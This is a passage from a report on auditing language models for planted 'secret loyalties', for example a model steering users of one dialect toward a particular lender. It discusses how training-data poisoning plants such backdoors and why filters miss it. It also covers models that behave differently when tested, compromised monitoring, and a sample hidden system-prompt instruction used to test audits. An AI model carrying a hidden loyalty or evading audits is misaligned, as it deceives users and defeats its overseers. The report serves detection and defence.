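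A model may also represent a trait clearly but make little use of it in its answers. When Robbani replaced a person's whole identity in the prompt, Mistral-7B's predictions of survey answers moved by less than 2% of their average error. Changing the activations had the clearest effect for one of the types of group that the model represented least accurately. So an auditor can't decide which traits matter by how accurately the model represents them. However, a newer model giving advice might rely more on the traits it infers than Mistral-7B did when predicting survey answers.

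A direction can also represent more than one trait. A push towards "Black" might make the user seem younger or more informal too, and a loyalty keyed to age would then look like one keyed to race. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking which other traits the push changes.

An audit can also look for the principal instead of the trait. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the target as a model that gives one actor a special role in guiding its actions that it doesn't give similar actors. It warns that such a role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and that a loyalty based on a simple trigger may leave fewer traces.

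Testing may be easier if the auditor can compare the model before and after a stage of training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training on a narrow subject changes a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). If a training stage meant to improve coding produced changes related to mortgages, the auditor would have reason to investigate. But a loyalty planted during a large, varied training run might be much harder to detect this way.

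### Real accounts and chat logs

Laboratory tests can miss cues that build up in real accounts over months. Volunteers could capture these cues by asking the chatbot the mortgage questions from their own accounts, first with memory on and then with it off, as in CITP's election study. The cue is then everything the chatbot has stored about the volunteer, and each account serves as its own control.

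A small sample would limit what the audit can detect. With 80 volunteers from the target group each giving one answer per cell, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is about 11 points, so the audit could reliably detect only a gap of about 31 points. If each volunteer asked ten different questions per cell, and the answers were independent, the detectable gap would fall to about 10 points. Answers from one account are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be between the two.

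An auditor can run many more trials with donated chat logs by placing each old conversation before a new mortgage question, as Kearney and colleagues did with public conversations. This reproduces the person's writing and topics, but not everything the company knows about the account, such as its age category. Both methods raise the privacy problems described in the last section.

### Training data and its origins

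A loyalty planted through training data may be visible in that data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was part of the attack, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the attack. When it was one in 32, one of the three with the highest rating did. These numbers are tiny, but finding a single conversation from an attack can be enough to start an investigation.

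The sample with five finds would have contained about 12 planted conversations, so the audit missed more than half even where it earned the highest rating. The planted conversations also encouraged political violence, which makes them easier to spot than a conversation in which an assistant recommends a real lender to a customer, since that looks like thousands of others.

Poisoned text is harder to find in a very large training set. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that removed 99.9% of poisoned text could still let through enough to plant a backdoor in a very large model, even if that text made up only about 0.0003% of the data. They consider it more practical to look for the examples behind a specific suspected behaviour. The reviewer could use results from the earlier steps of the audit to narrow the search, looking for mentions of Lender A alongside text in the suspected dialect.

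Records of where the data came from are useful even when the text looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers store the source and date of web text, note which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and log every change to a dataset. Suspicious examples that all entered on one night from one employee's account would be evidence of intent. A complete record of every training step would also be valuable, but they expect it to need too much storage.

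### Who needs access to what?

| Who | Access needed | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and journalists | Ordinary accounts and the public programming interface | Test labels, names and dialects, and work with volunteers |
| Independent auditors | A fixed version of the model, the system prompt, memory settings and a high usage limit | Run the full set of tests with rivals and controls |
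| White-box auditors | Internal activity, the ability to change it, and versions from before and after training | Test the inferred trait directly |
| Investigators with legal powers | Training data, access logs, contracts and staff testimony | Find out who planted a loyalty and why |

An auditor with only the first kind of access can still find a large loyalty, but couldn't tell whether it came from the model, the system prompt or another part of the product.

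Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public uses. Banerjee and Aarne suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one. This check would have been useful for DeepSeek-R1, since copies on different services gave different answers.

Someone other than the developer should supply the audit's tools. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends this to governments and warns that an attacker with access to a company's training systems could also compromise its monitoring. A grading model from the audited company might share the loyalty. The mortgage test doesn't need a grading model, because a simple program can count how often the audited model picks each lender.

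### What would a clean result show?

Before relying on a clean result, the auditor should check that the audit can find a loyalty. Wu and Xiao included such a check. In a test based on real hospital records, switching patients between two randomly drawn sets of insurance and admission details had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then changed the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid and made that information relevant to risk. The model's choices moved by 40 points, when about 10 would have been justified, so it could use the information.

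An auditor could test the audit itself by adding a secret instruction to the system prompt, such as "recommend Lender B to users who write in African American English", and seeing whether colleagues who don't know about it find it. If they find only four of 20 such instructions, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalties. An instruction is probably easier to find than a loyalty trained into the model, so even finding all 20 wouldn't guarantee that the audit would catch a trained loyalty.

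If the check goes well, a clean result can rule out large effects in the situations tested. Suppose the difference between A and B is zero, with the same standard error of 3.1 points. The confidence interval runs from about −6 to 6 points, so an average advantage of more than six points for A is unlikely. A narrower loyalty could still go undetected. If it raised A's share from 50% to 100% on one question in 20, the average would rise by only 2.5 points.

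How much a clean result should reassure us also depends on how likely a loyalty was before the audit. Suppose one model in 100 has a loyalty of the kind the audit covers, and the audit catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of models without one. After a clean result, the chance of such a loyalty falls from 1% to about 0.2%. After a positive result, it rises to only about 14%, so an accusation would need much more evidence. The audit doesn't change the chance of a loyalty to a principal not on its list.

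An audit that finds no loyalty also would not cover the next version of the model, or a model that detects the test and behaves differently in real use. A fair report would therefore read something like: "In this version of the model, we found no advantage above six points for any of these 30 companies, among these 20 groups of users, with these five kinds of cue."
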